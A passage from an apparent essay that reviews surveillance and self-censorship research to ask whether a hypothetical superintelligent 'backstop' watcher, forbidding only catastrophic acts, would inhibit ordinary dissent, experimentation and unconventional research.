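This result does not hold if every offence carries the same penalty. A person then defies a perfect watcher only if her boldness times the gap between her desired dissent and the tolerance exceeds the severity. The table shows what two people with a boldness of 2 would do if the authority noticed everything and tolerated dissent up to 0.2.

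| Punishment | Person who wants 0.6 | Person who wants 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| A penalty of 1 for any offence | Holds back to 0.2 | Does 0.8 |
| 1 × the amount above 0.2 | Does 0.6 | Does 0.8 |
| 3 × the amount above 0.2 | Holds back to 0.2 | Holds back to 0.2 |

For any population, some threat is severe enough to stop all dissent, and the authority then never has to carry it out. Daymude and colleagues also simulated an authority that started out moderate and changed its settings a little at a time. It usually reached such a policy when people were timid, but almost never when they were bold and wanted a moderate amount of dissent, because punishing so many of them took too many resources. Boldness would protect people less against a superintelligence, which might be able to punish millions of them using almost no resources.

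Santa Fe Institute's *Boldness is key to avoiding self-censorship, model shows* (2026) notes that the researchers had no data to test the model and left out people who support the authority. In Stoycheff's experiment, supporters of surveillance who thought the government was watching conformed most.

### When only catastrophe is forbidden

A backstop superintelligence would tolerate nearly everything. Its tolerance might be 0.99 on a scale where 1 stands for releasing an engineered plague. Almost everyone would then be compliant, and the model predicts that they would behave as if nobody were watching, however much the surveillance increased.

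The few people above the limit would include Bostrom's "apocalyptic residual", whom no punishment deters. The watcher would have to stop them physically, but the model cannot represent an act that is blocked, such as a forbidden request to Yudkowsky's Sysop. Boldness would not help anyone against a watcher that could block acts.

The model's prediction that nobody else would hold back assumes that the authority never punishes an innocent person, that nobody minds the watching itself, and that people respond to the current rules without worrying about next year's. It also assumes that people's wishes stay the same, whereas Foucault would expect someone who grew up under observation to come to want less.

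The model does allow for misunderstandings. Someone who thinks the tolerance is 0.3 when it is 0.99 will stay within 0.3 unless she is bold enough to risk the punishment. Daymude and colleagues illustrate their model with the drop in reading of Wikipedia articles about terrorism after the Snowden disclosures. But no law forbade reading those articles, so the drop fits the model only if readers thought they might be over the limit.

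### What observation alone might inhibit

If the watcher never made a mistake, everyone understood its rules, and it had never interfered with anything except preparations for mass killing, nobody would need to fear a wrongful accusation. Schauer's theory would then give people no reason to hold back, though they might still have other reasons.

People might dislike being judged. *Regulation, Power, and the Compliance Paradox* (2026) describes household workers whose employers monitored them with smart-home technology. In a follow-up three years after a 2022 study, the researchers found that employers increasingly used the technology to evaluate the workers as well. "They are judging everything I do," one worker said.

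The cameras in ten Finnish homes are a closer match because the researchers who installed them had no power to punish anyone. Nearly all the residents still changed their behaviour. Under a backstop, this kind of discomfort might discourage eccentric ways of living most. A widower who sets a place for his late wife at dinner might stop if he felt someone was forming an opinion of him.

However, the Finnish residents knew that people might see the recordings. Raveendhran and Fast's participants worried less about being judged when only an algorithm analysed their data. It is hard to predict whether a superintelligence would seem more like an algorithm or a person. It might understand the widower better than his neighbours do, which could make him either more embarrassed or less.

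People might also have nowhere to try things out and fail. Richards (2008) argues in *Intellectual Privacy* that people need to develop ideas in private to have anything interesting to say in public. Richards (2013) adds that surveillance of people's thinking, reading and conversations can stop them experimenting with new or controversial ideas. According to Stanford CIS, Richards has pointed out that current technology is built to create records and preserve drafts. A poet who has to write forty embarrassing lines to find a good one may write safer lines if a reader sees all forty.

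The best evidence for this comes from the Chinese phone factory, where workers behind curtains tried ideas they had not dared to try before. But the curtains hid them from managers who could blame them, while computers still counted their output and did not stop them from experimenting. A watcher that checked drafts only for danger, and showed them to nobody, might bother the poet as little as those computers bothered the workers.

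### Fear of what comes later

Even people who trust the watcher today might worry about what will happen to its records or whether its mandate will change. Scientists whose work attracted political attention have had similar worries. In 2003 members of the US Congress questioned grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), most of them for research on sexual behaviour. A list of more than 250 grants then reached the agency by mistake. The NIH reviewed every grant on it, defended them all and withdrew no money.

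Kempner (2008), in *The Chilling Effect*, surveyed the 162 researchers involved, and 82 responded. Of these, 51 percent said they now removed words such as "gay" and "needle-exchange" from the titles and abstracts of their applications, often on the advice of NIH staff. Seven percent had reframed studies to make them less sensitive, and 17 percent had dropped studies or decided not to renew them. About 10 percent said the controversy had strengthened their commitment to the research, but they also censored themselves.

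Of the findings on human watchers, this one comes closest to showing how a watcher that only looks might affect unconventional research, though it is still not very close. A few months before the list appeared, the House of Representatives had come within two votes of cancelling five of the grants, and the researchers needed to apply to the same agency again, whereas nobody would have to ask a backstop for money. The survey also had no comparison group, and researchers who had changed nothing may have been less likely to reply.

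More recent events suggest that such fears can be reasonable. *Still funded, no longer counted* (2026) discusses a class action over the NIH's grant reviews. According to the complaint, the agency introduced a new screening system in December 2025 based on words that were common in grants it had terminated earlier that year. The researchers who describe this claim have not seen the database of words.

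Political organisers would have particular reason to worry about a change of mandate, especially if they wanted to limit the watcher's powers. In one of Daymude and colleagues' simulations, the authority gradually came to tolerate all dissent, then suppressed nearly all of it. They compare this with Mao's Hundred Flowers Campaign of 1956–57, which encouraged people to criticise the Chinese government. Mao then sent thousands of outspoken critics to penal camps and labour exile. The comparison would not apply if nobody, including the watcher, could change the watcher's mandate. But this would reassure organisers only if they believed it, and a long record of tolerance would not prove it.

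Schneier on Security's *AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged* (2026) extends the argument to moral change. Same-sex relationships and recreational marijuana became widely accepted partly because people had experimented with them while they were illegal. The essay argues that this progress would have been impossible if AI had caught everyone who broke those laws. A backstop would not enforce such laws, so the argument applies to it only if its records reach the police or its mandate grows. People whose neighbours condemn the way they live might fear either outcome.

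Promising to delete the records might not reassure people. In Hermstrüwer and Dickert's *Sharing is Daring*, participants conformed more to social norms when they faced a salient choice about giving up their privacy, although the only immediate risk was that their information would appear on a Google website. A right to have the information deleted did not seem to reduce the effect. But the participants were thinking about a human audience, and such a watcher would not have to publish anything.

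### Pleasing the watcher

People might also try to live up to what they imagine the watcher values. Goergen's applicants presented themselves as more analytical when they expected an AI to assess them, although nobody had told them that it preferred analytical people. According to Goergen and colleagues, people are most likely to adapt in this way when they think they know what someone is assessing and which behaviour will make the best impression. Under a backstop with clear rules, people would know that it was assessing only danger. The applicants also stood to gain a job by making a good impression, which people under a backstop would not.

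When money is at stake, people may adapt even in work that the watcher does not control. In early 2025 the American press reported that federal agencies were screening research documents for words such as "women" and "climate crisis". *Science under Threat?* (Rohner, Vanden Eynde and Widmer, 2026) studies how economists responded in their working papers, which they can circulate without government approval.

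At universities that depended more on federal funding, the share of papers using flagged words about gender, race or the environment fell by 2.5 percentage points compared with other American universities. This is a substantial fall, since only about 11 percent of all papers in the study used such words. About half of the fall came from papers whose main question was about one of these subjects, which suggests that economists changed their topics as well as their vocabulary.

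The main estimate is of borderline statistical significance (p = 0.052). When the researchers classified economists by their own university instead of by where most of their team worked, the effect was smaller and not significant. The government had also cancelled or suspended nearly 2,000 National Science Foundation grants by January 2026. Rohner and colleagues think self-censorship explains the fall better than lost grants do, because the fall was similar when they excluded papers that acknowledged federal funding. But economists with no grant may still have feared for a future one, or for their university. The study supports the idea that people guess what a powerful funder wants, but it provides little evidence about how they would respond to a watcher that funds nobody.

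### Small losses at many steps

Even a weak inhibition could matter if it affected every stage of a project. Suppose an amateur wants to find out whether a fungus from her cellar can break down plastic. She has to read about fungi, write to a specialist, grow samples, show someone her first results and ask for money. Now suppose that being watched makes 5 percent of people give up at each step.

If 5 percent of people drop out at each of five steps and the losses are independent, 77 percent finish (0.95^5). But if the same 5 percent would drop out at every step, they all leave at the first one and 95 percent finish. An experiment that measured only the first step would show a 5 percent loss in both cases.

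The evidence doesn't favour either extreme. Some people seem more inclined to hold back than others. In *Taboos and Self-Censorship Among U.S. Psychology Professors*, more conservative professors censored themselves more on all ten controversial conclusions in the study. This suggests that losses at different steps would overlap. But the correlations ranged from 0.20 to 0.35, so political views explained at most about 12 percent of the variation on any one topic.

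However, the people who hold back do not seem to be a small, separate group. Festic and colleagues planned separate discussions with participants who were inhibited by reminders of surveillance and those who were not, but found nobody for the second group. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because each person answered only a limited number of prompts, and someone could look inhibited on at least one of the measures by chance alone.

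A mixture seems more likely. Suppose a fifth of people have a 25 percent chance of giving up at each step, and the rest never do. Again, 5 percent give up at the first step, but 85 percent finish. Nobody has followed people through a whole project to find out which pattern is closest to the truth.

The 5 percent is also an assumption, similar in size to the effects a reminder had on searching and disclosure in the Swiss experiment. But those effects may have been brief, and someone who puts off writing to a specialist today may do it next week. If half of those who gave up at each step came back, 88 percent would finish even if the losses were independent.

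An average could also hide a much larger loss among unusual projects. Suppose only people working on the strangest tenth of projects give up, and half of those remaining drop out at each of five steps. The first step loses 5 percent of all projects, and about 90 percent of all projects still get finished. But only 3 percent of the strange ones do (0.5^5). A society could lose most of its unconventional research this way with little change in its total output.

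### Why people might carry on as before

People often get used to being watched. Americans' interest in privacy faded within weeks of the Snowden disclosures, and concern in the Finnish homes levelled off after about three months. *Temporal Dynamics of Chilling Effects of Dataveillance* (Odermatt, Kappeler and colleagues, 2024) reports early results from the Swiss experiment, in which participants grew more comfortable sharing opinions even as their sense of being watched rose from 3.53 to 3.80 on a five-point scale.

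A backstop might be easier to get used to than any of these watchers. The Swiss participants kept reading articles about data collection, and scandals regularly remind internet users that companies are tracking them. A watcher that never leaked anything and hardly ever acted would give few such reminders. People would notice it mainly when it stopped an attack, and most would probably welcome that.

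The same studies show the limits of this argument. Odermatt and colleagues say people grew more comfortable expressing opinions because chilling effects faded, but less willing to disclose personal information because chilling effects built up, so their theory did not predict which would happen. The Finnish residents may have felt less concerned only because they had changed their behaviour.

People might also be indifferent to a watcher that never acts on ordinary conduct. Washington's police officers behaved no differently with body cameras, perhaps because they expected nobody to watch the footage. Like Bentham's prisoners, people under a backstop could test how strict the watcher was. If someone wrote bad poems, joined a strange commune and campaigned against the watcher for thirty years without a response, her neighbours would have good reason to think that it did not care.

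The police officers could count on nobody having time to watch, whereas a superintelligence would see and understand everything. People would have to trust that it did not mind what they did and would not mind later. If it took no action for thirty years, that would be good evidence that it had not minded so far, but the records from those years would still exist.

### Less fear of other people

A watcher might even lead people to attempt more. If it reliably stopped anyone from misusing a dangerous discovery, governments would have less reason to restrict whole fields of research. Bostrom argues that effective surveillance, combined with effective global governance, would make it safe to continue developing science and technology even in a vulnerable world. On this view, the alternative to the watcher may be a ban on home biology, which would leave the amateur with her fungus less free.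 This depends on how dangerous technology turns out to be, which we can't learn from studies of surveillance.

Bostrom also suggests that better control of crime could build trust and so allow new kinds of social and economic activity to flourish. The best evidence for something like this is a survey of more than 1,200 American internet users. *When Law Frees Us to Speak* (Citron and Penney, 2019) reports how they said they would react to a new law with tough penalties for online harassment. Women responded more favourably than men on three of four measures: spending time online, sharing things they had made, and contributing to social networks. Harassment drives many women off the internet, so threatening harassers with punishment could free those women to take part.

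These answers were about an imaginary law, and the difference between women and men does not show that women would do more than they do now. Sixty-two percent of all respondents said the law would make them more likely to speak or write about certain topics or would make no difference, so up to 38 percent would be less likely to. Penney reported that 62 percent would be less likely to under government monitoring. Threatening people who harass others therefore seems to inhibit fewer people than watching everybody, but a backstop would have to watch everybody.

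A backstop would also leave most fears of other people untouched, because it would ignore harassment, burglary and vindictive employers. Researchers would still have to worry about their colleagues. According to *Prosocial motives underlie scientific censorship by scientists*, 9 to 25 percent of academics in surveys, and 43 percent of PhD students, supported campaigns to dismiss scholars who reported controversial findings. Bostrom describes how surveillance could make people blandly conventional, and the dangers he mentions, an outrage mob and a permanent mark on someone's résumé, both come from other people.

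A watcher would need a much wider mandate to free people from such fears. A woman afraid of a violent former partner might travel, speak and work more freely under the Sysop or Bostrom's freedom tags. But to protect her, the watcher would have to judge quarrels, threats and intentions, for which clear rules are harder to write. Other people would then have more reason to wonder how their own behaviour looked.
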